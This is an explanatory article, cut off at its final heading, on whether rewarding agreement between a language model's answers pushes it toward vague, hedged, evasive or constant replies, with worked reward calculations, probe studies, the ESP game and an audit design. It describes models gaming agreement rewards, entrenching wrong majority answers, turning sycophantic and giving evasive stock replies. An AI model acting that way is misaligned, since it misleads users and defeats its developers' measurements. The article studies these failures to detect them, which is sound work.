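# Does rewarding self-consistency make language models vague, hedging or evasive?

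## What agreement rewards are and what counts as a bland answer

An agreement reward is a score that rises when a language model's answers to the same question, or to equivalent questions, match each other. Developers use these scores to choose among a model's answers and to train models. The scores are appealing because they can be computed without knowing the correct answer. But a model's answers can also match because it repeats the same mistake, or because they are too vague to conflict. Even some advocates of the method worry that training might make models give vague answers more often.

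### Sampling, rollouts and rewards

A language model has no single stored reply to a question such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible answer y, and the software draws a reply, called a sample, at random from that distribution. Einstein was born on March 14, 1879, but twenty samples might include a dozen that give March 14, several that give March 10 and one that gives 1880. *Internalizing Self-Consistency in Language Models* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) describes such contradictions on identical prompts as common. Rewording the question as "What is Einstein's date of birth?" can shift the answers again, because the new wording is a different x with its own distribution, even though the meaning is the same.

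Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of a model's responses. The model produces complete responses (rollouts), a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Many current methods draw several rollouts per prompt and compare them. For example, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) drew eight per prompt and credited each with its own reward minus the average reward of the other seven.

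In that recipe, an agreement reward could be the share of the other seven rollouts that give the identical date. If five of eight rollouts give March 14, 1879, two give March 10 and one gives 1880, each March 14 gets a reward of 4/7, each March 10 gets 1/7, and 1880 gets zero. Subtracting the average reward of the other seven rollouts leaves credits of about +0.20, −0.29 and −0.45, so the update pushes the model toward March 14. The calculation doesn't use the true date, so if five rollouts had given March 10 instead, the update would have pushed the model toward March 10.

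Most training of this sort also includes a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a reference model, usually the same model before this round of training. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A heavy penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, discouraging both good and bad changes.

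### Three places to look for agreement, and two uses for it

The Einstein example was about agreement between samples from the same prompt. A developer can also check for agreement across paraphrases, which are different wordings of a question, or across user framings, where the question stays the same but the user's stated belief changes. For example, one user writes "Einstein was born in 1880, right?" and another writes "1879, right?" A model that says yes to both is sycophantic, meaning that it bends its answer toward what the user seems to believe. Comparing framings takes more care than comparing paraphrases, because only the first user needs a correction. The two replies should agree on the date but not be identical.

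Agreement can be used to select an output or to train the model. Self-consistency decoding draws several answers to one question and returns the most frequent, without changing the model. It can only return an answer the model already gives. Consistency training changes the model itself, so any habit that earned agreement during training can appear later on questions that were not in the training. Samanta and colleagues work on consistency training, aiming to make the model consistent without voting.

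### The case for self-consistency, and its authors' warning

In *Position*, first posted in March 2026, Pres, Li and colleagues bring these cases under one formula. They argue that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency. They point out that ordinary training scores each response in isolation, so it misses contradictions between responses. In their example, a model assures one user that the flavouring MSG is totally safe and agrees with another that people should not eat too much of it, and each reply looks reasonable on its own.

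Their general objective takes a set of related prompts, draws one response to each, and scores the whole set with an agreement function φ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\,\ldots,\,y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[\phi(x_1,\ldots,x_n,\,y_1,\ldots,y_n)\big]$$

This is the average agreement score, φ, over the responses that the model with parameters θ would give. In the simplest version, φ is 0 when the responses are consistent and −1 when they are not. To build φ, a designer specifies which prompts belong together, such as paraphrases, and how their answers must relate. The required relation greatly affects which answers count as consistent. For example, "1879" and "March 14, 1879" do not contradict each other but carry different information, so the pair passes a rule that only forbids contradictions and fails one that requires equivalence.

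Pres and colleagues concede that a model might score well on φ and still be useless, because training could settle on "overly conservative behaviors that trivially avoid contradiction". They suggest either training for consistency jointly with standard objectives that reward helpfulness and specificity, or applying it as a later refinement with a penalty on drifting from the pretrained model. In the August 2026 conference version, they give the point more weight by adding to the formal set-up that a trainer should, in general, optimize φ together with a term that scores each response on its own, "to prevent trivial solutions". Their examples of such a term include a fit to known answers, which can pull a model toward the exact date, and a KL penalty, which offers less protection because it only keeps the model near where it started.

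The paper argues for this warning but reports no experiment on it. The warning has a precedent in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), whose method uses a model's internal states to assign probabilities to a statement and its negation, and requires the two to be consistent. Assigning 0.5 to both meets that requirement without indicating which is true, so the method also rewards confidence. There is also evidence that consistency training has side effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that, in models with deliberately induced faults, it suppressed some of the faults and amplified sycophancy. Sycophancy is different from vagueness, though, since a sycophantic answer can be definite.

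### Five outcomes behind one word

"Overly conservative" is not precise enough to test, and neither is "bland", the usual complaint. At least five different things go by that name.

| Outcome | Example reply to "When was Einstein born?" | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated hedging | "1879, and I think March 14, but I'm unsure of the day," from a model that often gets such days wrong | No |
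| Indiscriminate hedging | "Possibly March 14, 1879, though accounts may vary," from a model that reliably gets it right | Yes |
| Evasion | "Einstein's birth is a fascinating chapter in the history of science." | Yes, if the model could answer |
| Coarsening | "In the late nineteenth century." | Only if the model could reliably say more |
| Confident majority or constant answer | "March 10, 1879," in every sample; or "1879" in reply to every question on any subject | The majority answer when it is wrong; the constant answer always |

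The two kinds of hedging differ in where the doubt appears, not in how much of it there is. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives a fairly good example of calibrated hedging. When a Qwen model marked a claim from its own knowledge as confident or certain, the claim was right 79.9% of the time. With "I believe" or "likely" the figure was 41.7%, and with "not sure" or "possibly" it was 28.3%, so a reader could use these words to judge how far to trust a claim. However, the model wrote no hedge in 67% of its answers, and only 58.7% of those were right.

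By default, models hedge less informatively than that. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was only a weak signal of which answers were wrong, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So if a model hedges more after new training, that isn't necessarily bad, because many of its wrong answers should have been hedged already.

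Counting hedge words misses this distinction. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, treats systematic hedging as a way of gaming the automated judge. It allows one hedge per 90 words without penalty, which leaves room for occasional honest doubt, and cuts the reward by about a tenth for each additional hedge. But it counts hedges by matching the caption against a fixed list of patterns, so beyond the allowance a warranted "possibly" lowers the reward as much as an empty one.

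Evasion is the outcome that AI companies condemn most plainly. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. One unacceptable reply declines to discuss it. Another describes the square's cultural significance and monuments but leaves out the events of 1989. The Model Spec also rejects "a complex question with many differing perspectives" as a reply to whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, though OpenAI wants models to be forthright about real uncertainty. Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberate vagueness meant to avoid controversy or placate people.

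An honest "I don't know" also leaves the question unanswered, but it is sometimes the best reply. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a simple rule for when. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is negative when p is less than λ/(1 + λ). The model should abstain below that threshold, which is 50% for λ = 1, the value the paper suggests for homework help, and 99% for λ = 100, its value for medical diagnosis. At homework stakes, a model with a 40% chance of getting the Einstein question right should say "I don't know", while a model with a 95% chance should answer.

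Coarsening is harder to spot, because a coarse answer is usually true. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* (2000) notes that George Washington died in 1799, in the 18th century and in the second millennium, but that only the first answer, or possibly the first two, would be useful. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) therefore scores answers for informativeness as well as accuracy. Both "1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as correct for Barack Obama's date of birth, but the full date counts as more informative.

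The best argument that coarsening can be a virtue comes from *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026), which also uses the example of Einstein's birth date. A model's samples disagree about the day and month but all fall in 1879, so the sensible answer is 1879. A hedge such as "Probably March 10, 1879" would be less useful because it doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. The paper's scoring rule gives 1 for a correct day, about 0.54 for a correct year, 0.18 for a correct century, 0 for no answer and −1 for an error. Under that rule, a model that is certain of the year should give the full date if its chance of getting the day right is above roughly 77%, and only the year if it is below that.

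Ellinger and Groh then trained models to behave this way. They drew 20 samples per question and used as the training target the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared, or "I don't know" if there was none. Requiring agreement deliberately makes answers coarser here. For three of the four models, this training worked better than a flat rule that no answer could be more specific than one fixed level, even when that level was chosen afterwards to suit the test, but the flat rule worked better for the largest model. They acknowledge that a value the model keeps repeating may still be false.

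The last row of the table is hardly "bland", since nothing in it is vague. A model that says March 10 every time is specific, fluent and wrong. Giving the same answer to every question is equally definite. A medical image model in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) ended up doing this after being trained only to agree across paraphrases. Both kinds of answer belong in the list because they get full marks for agreement and a test that looked only for hedges and broad dates would miss them.

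### The question in testable form

Less specific answers are more likely to be correct, so accuracy alone can't show whether a model has become vaguer. When Ellinger and Groh cut one model's dates down to the year, its accuracy rose from 38% to 75%, although the model had learned nothing new. A fair comparison therefore has to hold accuracy constant and measure how informative the correct answers are. It also has to look separately at questions the model could already answer, for instance those it got right in most samples before the extra training, because it has no good reason to express doubt on them.

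A gain in consistency also doesn't show that an agreement reward would have the same effects as the training that produced the gain. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded their model for the quality of its moral arguments, not for agreement. Afterwards, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Indirect, hedged advice also fell, from 25.5% to 6.2% by the model's own scoring and by a smaller 10.6 points according to a larger judge model. Isolating the effect of an agreement reward requires running the same training with and without it, then checking whether, at equal accuracy, the reward makes answers less specific or makes the model hedge more on questions it could have answered.

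## Working out which answer an agreement reward favours

A designer can predict much of an agreement reward's effect before training. To do this, they need the model's probability for each answer and the agreement function, which is the rule that decides whether two answers count as agreeing. For the same model and question, changing only this rule can change the favoured answer from one that is precise but false to one that is vague but true.

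### Exact match

Suppose a user asks when a cinema opened. The correct answer is 1925, but the model answers "1923" 40% of the time, "1925" 30% and "the 1920s" 30%. Each sample's reward is the fraction of the other samples that match it exactly. On average, "1923" therefore gets a reward of 0.40, while the other two answers get 0.30 each.

In general, an answer with probability p earns p. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse training on a single question with this reward. The mean reward over everything the model says is

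$$\bar R=\sum_i p_i R_i=\sum_i p_i^2=0.40^2+0.30^2+0.30^2=0.34$$

This is also the probability that two samples match. Its maximum is 1, which the model reaches by putting all its probability on any single answer. A model that always outputs "1923" scores 1, and so does a model that always outputs "1925" or always outputs "I can't help with that."

The starting probabilities decide which of these maxima training heads for. In the simplest form of the policy-gradient update, the natural policy gradient, each answer's probability grows or shrinks according to how its reward compares with the mean:

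$$p_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta(R_i-\bar R)}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta(R_j-\bar R)}}$$

Here η is the step size. If the steps are small, answers with rewards above the mean gain probability and those with rewards below it lose probability. Only "1923", with a reward of 0.4, is above the mean of 0.34. A fairly large step, η = 1, raises its probability from 40% to 42.4% and lowers the others to 28.8% each. Its reward is then 0.424, so its advantage is larger at the next step, and its probability keeps rising until the model gives almost no other answer. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each answer's update by that answer's probability, which slows changes to rare answers but favours the same answer here.

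Other versions of the reward are also highest when every sample agrees. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes methods that reward low entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread, which is zero at full agreement. Many methods instead use a majority vote, giving 1 to samples that match the group's most frequent answer and 0 to the rest. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that, when the randomness of sampling is averaged out, this reward drives the answer that was most likely before training to probability 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar result and classes it as reward hacking when that answer is wrong.

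So the reward reinforces the correct answer only when the model already gives it more often than any other. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with two possible answers, the model must be right more than half the time. With more answers, a smaller share can be enough. In the cinema example, the most common answer is wrong and has a 40% share.

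A small lead can still be lost, though, because real training votes with small groups of samples. With three samples per group and ties broken at random, "1923" wins only 42% of the votes in the example, so most votes go to other answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start close together, sampling noise in the first steps largely determines which one wins. In a simulated question with ten options and two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. They also trained real models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and the leading answer did not change in any of them.

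A designer might try to prevent this lock-in by adding a term that pulls the model toward giving all its answers equally often. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong the pull must be. For the cinema question, under the ordinary policy gradient, the threshold is 0.36. At that strength, the reward pushes "1923" up by 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024, and the extra term pulls it down by the same amount, 0.36 × (0.40 − 0.333). If the pull is weaker, "1923" ends up with more than half the probability, and if it is stronger, all three answers move to a third each.

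Neither result makes the model settle on 1925. Hwang and Hwang prove that a pull which treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order of probability, so it can't correct a wrong majority. The pull can keep the correct answer among the samples, which helps if the developer has another way to recognise it.

### Absence of contradiction

Now suppose two answers agree unless they contradict each other. "1923" contradicts only "1925", so it scores 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. "1925" scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. "The 1920s" contradicts neither, so it scores 1.00. The mean score is 0.76, and only the vague answer is above it.

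| Answer | Start | Exact match: reward | Exact match: after one step | No contradiction: reward | No contradiction: after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1923" | 40% | 0.40 | 42.4% | 0.70 | 37.2% |
| "1925" | 30% | 0.30 | 28.8% | 0.60 | 25.2% |
| "the 1920s" | 30% | 0.30 | 28.8% | 1.00 | 37.6% |
| Mean reward | | 0.34 | | 0.76 | |

A single step at η = 1 makes the vague answer the most common one. Measured accuracy would then rise, because the vague answer is true and "1923" is false.

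The vague answer doesn't necessarily take over completely. If a is the probability of "1923" and b is the probability of "1925", the mean reward is 1 − 2ab, because two samples conflict only when they name different years. The reward reaches 1 once either year disappears. Under small natural-gradient steps, the ratio (a − ½)/(b − ½) stays at its starting value of ½, so a is 0.25 when b reaches zero. Training stops there because no contradictions remain, leaving 25% "1923" and 75% "the 1920s". The ordinary policy gradient eliminates "1925" more slowly, and the vague answer keeps gaining while any contradictions remain. From this start, its probability approaches 100%, but ever more slowly.

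The outcome also depends on the starting distribution. If the model had begun with 60% "1923", 20% "1925" and 20% "the 1920s", "1923" would score 0.80 against a mean of 0.76, so both it and the vague answer would become more common, at least at first. The vague answer has the largest advantage when the model's specific answers conflict. The reward can only strengthen answers that appear in the samples, so a model that never produces "the 1920s" won't start doing so on this question unless it learns to from training on other questions.

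Coarsening is only one way to earn the full 1.00. An honest admission of ignorance ("I don't know"), an empty hedge ("Possibly 1923") and an evasion (a remark about the charm of old cinemas) get the same score, because none of them contradicts "1925".

One of the example agreement functions proposed by Pres and colleagues requires only that two responses be "factually consistent". With their scores of 0 and −1, this is the rule above with 1 subtracted from every reward, which leaves each answer's distance from the mean unchanged. Their worry about overly conservative answers therefore follows from this example. Their sycophancy example is stricter and requires the responses to be semantically equivalent.

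### Requiring the same information

Under an equivalence rule, "1923" and "the 1920s" no longer agree, so the rewards return to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and "1923" again gets the highest reward. This rule improves on exact match by counting "It opened in 1923" and "1923" as the same answer.

Some rules fall between the two, and their effect depends on which answer must imply the other. If an answer earns credit only when the other sample implies it, "the 1920s" earns 1.00 because both years imply it, while "1923" earns 0.40 and "1925" earns 0.30. If an answer instead earns credit when it implies the other sample, the rewards become 0.70 for "1923", 0.60 for "1925" and 0.30 for "the 1920s". The mean reward is 0.55 under both rules, so the first strengthens only the vague answer and the second strengthens both years, although a designer could loosely describe either as checking whether one answer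 supports the other. The second rule can also reward a precise date that the model has no basis for.

Rewarding equivalence can still favour a vague answer. A model that knows the decade but not the year might give each year from 1920 to 1929 with probability 7% and say "the 1920s" the other 30% of the time. Under exact match or equivalence, each year gets a reward of 0.07 and "the 1920s" gets 0.30, because the specific answers are divided among ten years. That is probably a good result here, as no single year deserves much confidence. Stock refusals can benefit in the same way with less justification, because a model tends to repeat a refusal in nearly the same words while its attempts at a hard question vary.

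### Comparing probabilities instead of samples

Some training methods compare the model's probabilities directly. For a yes-or-no question in two wordings, a simple loss (a score to minimise) is (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "yes" under each wording. This loss is zero for a model that gives 50/50 to every question, and also for one that is certain of "yes" every time. Both models can ignore the content of the question.

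If the reward is exact match between two samples, a model that always answers "yes" gets 1, while a 50/50 model gets an average of 0.5 because its samples match half the time. Exact match therefore discourages indecision, which is a risk when the reward compares probabilities instead.

The squared loss pushes a model's probabilities of answering "yes" to two wordings together with equal force. If each can move freely, they meet at their average, so the loss produces indecision only where the model's existing answers conflict. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would meet at 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.7 would meet at 0.8.

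The designers of contrast-consistent search, the method of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had to deal with this problem. The method doesn't change the language model. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to answer yes-or-no questions without ever seeing the correct answers. For each question, it gives the model one statement that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". The probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Exactly one statement should be true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. The first loss term penalises departures from that:

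$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2$$

Because 0.5 and 0.5 would satisfy this term on every question, the designers added a second one, which is zero only if the probe firmly rejects at least one of the statements:

$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

At 0.5 and 0.5, the confidence term is 0.25, so indecision now increases the loss. At 1 and 0, both terms are zero. The confidence term would not work alone either, because it is also zero when a probe assigns zero probability to both statements (p⁺ = p⁻ = 0). The consistency term is 1 in that case.

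Together the terms exclude indecision, but they don't favour true answers over false ones. A probe that gives 0 and 1 where it should give 1 and 0 has the same perfect loss as a correct probe. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any rule that assigns a yes or a no to each question, including "always yes", some set of probabilities follows that rule and has the best possible loss.

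Contrast-consistent search has a partial defence against a probe that accepts every "Yes" statement and rejects every "No" statement. Before training the probe, it subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements. A linear probe then gives the two groups the same average score, so it can't separate them completely. This doesn't exclude rules whose answers vary between questions.

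Farquhar and colleagues showed this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, they inserted a character called Alice who gave an opinion of each review, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

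On ordinary data the method had done fairly well, averaging 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the model's own answers after an adjustment for its bias toward one option, and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct answers. But Farquhar and colleagues cite evidence that a standard statistical technique without the consistency loss is 97–98% as effective, which suggests that the loss contributed little to the accuracy. A better explanation is that truth is often the most prominent yes-or-no distinction in the activations, and the probe finds whatever is most prominent. The cinema example is similar in that many solutions score perfectly and something other than the score determines which one is chosen.

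### Asking a model to check its own answers

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) encountered the problem of constant answers in a different setting, when testing whether a model endorses what it has just written. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to 7 + 8 but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The obvious measure is how often the model, acting as validator, approves the answer it gave as generator, but a validator that replies "correct" to everything gets a perfect score.

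To prevent this, they made the right verdict unpredictable. On some tasks, they prompted the generator at random for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, so that a consistent validator had to approve the first and reject the second. On others, they put two candidate answers in random order and asked the validator to choose. A validator that ignores the content scores about 50% on these tasks. By this measure, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, 59.9%. The researchers left the GPT models out of a task on harmful questions because those models gave the same stock reply whatever the prompt. That reply was evasive, and a consistency score without the randomisation could have rewarded it.

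Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca on only the pairs of answers and verdicts that passed the check. With improved prompts for arithmetic, its consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1% after three rounds, while training on all the pairs gave a consistency of 63.4%. With the constant answer excluded, rewarding agreement also improved the quality of the generated answers by an average of 16% and the accuracy of the verdicts by 6.3%.

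However, randomising the verdict only stops a model from passing with a constant answer. A model that writes "1923" and then confidently endorses it still passes. "The 1920s" might pass even more easily, because a decade is easier to verify than a year.

### People rewarded for agreeing

Researchers studied the same incentive in people years before anyone used it to train language models. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) introduced the ESP game as a way to collect image labels. Two strangers see the same image and type words until both have typed the same one. They can't see each other's guesses, and they are never asked to describe the image. The matching word becomes a label, the pair earn points, and they move on to the next image, trying to get through 15 in two and a half minutes.

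Players of such a game have a reason to give generic answers. In an example from *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014), a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because the other player may not know the species. If both players can recognise a dog but only one can recognise a dachshund, only "dog" is common knowledge between them. Waggoner and Chen prove that answering from common knowledge is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who alone departs from it earns less.

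They also prove that no scheme for collecting answers it can't check can guarantee anything more specific without assumptions about what the players know. Nearly all such schemes also have equilibria in which the answers carry no information. Von Ahn and Dabbish had anticipated an extreme case, in which players agree over the internet to type "a" for every image.

Agreement can even pull people away from an answer that both know to be right. Waggoner and Chen give an example with two possible answers, here A and B, and three situations:

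- In the first situation, with probability 0.40, the answer is A.
- In the second, with probability 0.35, the answer is B.
- In the third, with probability 0.25, the answer is also B.

Ann can tell whether the answer is A or B, but she can't tell the second situation from the third. Ben can recognise the third, but he can't tell the first from the second. When Ben is unsure, A is slightly more likely (53%), so he says A. When Ann knows that the answer is B, there is a 58% chance that Ben is unsure and will say A, so she does better by saying A too. Since Ann then always says A, Ben does better by always saying A as well. In the third situation, they therefore both say A even though they both know that the answer is B.

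This reasoning only partly applies to language models. Samples from a single prompt all come from the same model with the same information, so there is no less knowledgeable partner to allow for. It applies better when the prompts differ, for example when one wording brings out a detail that another doesn't. The answer most likely to match across all the wordings may then be the part they all bring out, such as the decade.

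Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling effort. Players choose whether to think only of common words (low effort) or to search more widely (high effort), and then choose the order in which to type their words. If players only want to match quickly, in equilibrium they make low effort and type their most common words first. Low effort is the best reply even to a partner who makes high effort. This result holds unless all words are equally common. If players prefer to match on rare words, typing the rarest words first becomes an equilibrium, which is an early argument for adding a specificity term to an agreement reward.

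The labels people produced fit this account, since players could agree repeatedly while adding almost no new information. For *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic (2008) wrote a program that played without looking at the images. It predicted likely words from the labels an image already had, and it matched its human partner on 69% of images. Jain and Parkes also report, from this line of work, that 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man".

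Von Ahn and Dabbish had built in a remedy called taboo words. Once a pair agrees on a word for an image, later pairs can't use it for that image, and the game shows up to six such words. The first labels tend to be the most general, such as "man" or "picture", so ruling them out should force players to be more specific.

Taboo words work less well than they might, because seeing them influences what players think of next. In an experiment reported in *Don't Look Here*, Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) found that players suggested words related to the taboo ones, which reduced the variety of labels. In their example, a player who sees that "dog" is taboo may think of "animal", which is even more general. Weber and colleagues' program likewise did better, at 81%, on images that had at least one taboo word it could use as a clue.

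Taboo words would also be hard to apply to factual questions. Many labels can be correct for a picture, but a question such as what year a cinema opened has only one correct answer, so forbidding the answer the model's samples agree on would sometimes rule out the correct one. Banning known generic replies would be safer, although a model could find new ones.

### Agreement functions compared

The table shows which answers each rule favours when nothing else contributes to the reward.

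| Agreement function | What earns a perfect score | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, majority vote or low entropy | Any single answer, repeated | The starting majority, right or wrong; usually specific, but vague or a refusal if that is the most common reply |
| Same information | Any single meaning, repeated | The starting majority, after merging different wordings |
| No contradiction | Any set of compatible answers | Vague, hedged or evasive |
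| The other sample must imply the answer | Any single meaning, repeated | Vague |
| The answer must imply the other sample | Any single meaning, repeated | Specific, possibly more precise than the model's knowledge allows |
| Equal probabilities across wordings | Any probabilities that don't change with the wording | Undecided where the wordings conflict; a constant answer also passes |
| Equal probabilities plus a confidence term | Any confident yes-or-no rule | Whatever distinction is most prominent; undecided answers fail |
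| Model approves its own answer | Approving everything | A constant "correct" |
| Same, with the right verdict randomised | Any answer that the model reliably tells apart from a wrong one | Confident answers, right or wrong, and vague ones; a constant verdict fails |
| Matching a partner who knows different things | Any shared answer | Generic |

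## Measuring whether answers have become vaguer or more evasive

To measure the effect of an agreement reward, an evaluator needs questions with known answers, none of them in the training data, and the model's replies from before and after training. It helps to ask each question in two ways. In the free version, the model replies as it would to a user, so it may hedge, decline or answer with a decade. The forced version requires one specific answer in a fixed form, such as a year, with no qualification. If the forced answers are as accurate as before but the free answers contain less information, the model has become vaguer without losing knowledge.

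| Measure | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | Share of forced answers that are correct | How the model replies when it is free to hedge |
| Hedging rate | Share of free answers that express doubt | Whether the doubt is warranted |
| Split hedging | Hedging rate where the forced answer is right, and separately where it is wrong | Coarse answers and refusals |
| Refusal rate | Share of free replies that give no answer to the question | Coarse answers, and whether declining was the right choice |
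| Specificity | Share of answers that became broader, minus the share that became narrower | Hedges, and changes that are neither broader nor narrower |
| Dependence on the question | How often a reply can be matched to the question that produced it | Evasions that mention the subject of the question |

The version that forces an answer can't also test for evasion, because it suppresses evasion. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several models, all now old, refused more often when the prompt left them room not to answer. When asked to judge offensiveness, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of such prompts.

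The forced answers also divide the questions into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Training can move questions from one group to the other, so the split is worth making twice. Splitting by the forced answers from before training shows whether the model now hedges on questions it used to get right, while splitting by those from after training shows whether it hedges more on the questions it now gets wrong.

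### An audit of 100 questions

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if forced to answer every question. Before training, it hedges on 10 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. A developer trains two copies of the model, each with a different agreement reward, and neither copy's forced answers change.

| | Before | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges on the 60 it gets right | 10 (17%) | 10 (17%) | 19 (32%) |
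| Hedges on the 40 it gets wrong | 20 (50%) | 35 (88%) | 26 (65%) |
| All hedges | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Unhedged answers that are right | 50 of 70 (71%) | 50 of 55 (91%) | 41 of 55 (75%) |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Both runs raise the hedging rate from 30% to 45%, so a developer who tracked only that number couldn't tell them apart. In run A, all 15 new hedges are on questions the model gets wrong, and calibration improves. In run B, the hedging rate rises 15 points both on questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong, so the model hedges nine more correct answers. Its unhedged answers are only slightly more reliable than before.

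AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, puts the comparison in one number. Take one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The pair scores 1 if only the wrong answer carries a hedge, 0 if only the right one does, and 0.5 if both or neither do. AUROC is the average over all such pairs. At 1 the hedges separate wrong answers from right ones perfectly, and at 0.5 they are no better than chance. When an answer either has a hedge or doesn't, the result depends only on the two hedging rates, h:

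$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_{\text{wrong}}-h_{\text{right}})$$

Run B's AUROC stays at 0.67 because adding 15 points to both rates leaves the difference between them unchanged. The hedges separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before, but there are more of them, and AUROC doesn't measure that increase. The two rates should therefore always appear beside the AUROC.

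Calibration scores have a different limitation, which is that a model can score perfectly even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this with a model that states the same confidence every time. If the model in the audit said "I'm 60% sure" about all 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 60 of them are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as chance.

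A hundred questions is also too few to settle a close case. If run B added hedges to nine of the 60 questions and removed none, a change that lopsided would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If it added hedges to 15 and removed them from six, the total number of hedged answers would be the same, but the probability would be about 8%. The evaluator needs per-question results to distinguish these cases.

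### How much models hedge already

*Wrong with Confidence* gives a base rate for split hedging. In May 2026, its researchers asked 142 factual questions of five models with public weights (gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B). They asked each question in full and again with its main subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters coded any doubt the models expressed without being asked how confident they were.

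The models did not hedge on 75.3% of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. They hedged on the other 24.7% and on 11.1% of right answers, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the model in the audit already did better than this before its training.

Half the prompts were deliberately incomplete, so the figures for the complete questions are more comparable to an ordinary audit. On the complete questions, the models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones. On the incomplete questions, they hedged 27.3% of wrong answers and 16.4% of right ones. In a more specialised field, hedging can be no better than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tests knowledge of MRI physics and scanner operation, analysed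 5,460 free-text responses from four models and found an AUROC of about 0.50.

The models' words alone seem to convey less about their uncertainty than they could. According to Yona, Geva and Matias, signals taken from a model's probabilities or repeated samples typically reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. These signals are still too weak to justify refusing whenever the model is in doubt. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers available, which is a good reason not to treat every increase in hedging as damage.

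The measured rate of hedging also depends heavily on which words count as hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" in a middle category with plain statements. *Don't Pick a Winner* treated "likely" as a sign of doubt, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The raters in *Wrong with Confidence* at first agreed only moderately on verbal uncertainty (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring again. An evaluator should settle the definition before training starts and have raters apply it to both sets of replies without knowing which set is which.

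### Refusals and evasions

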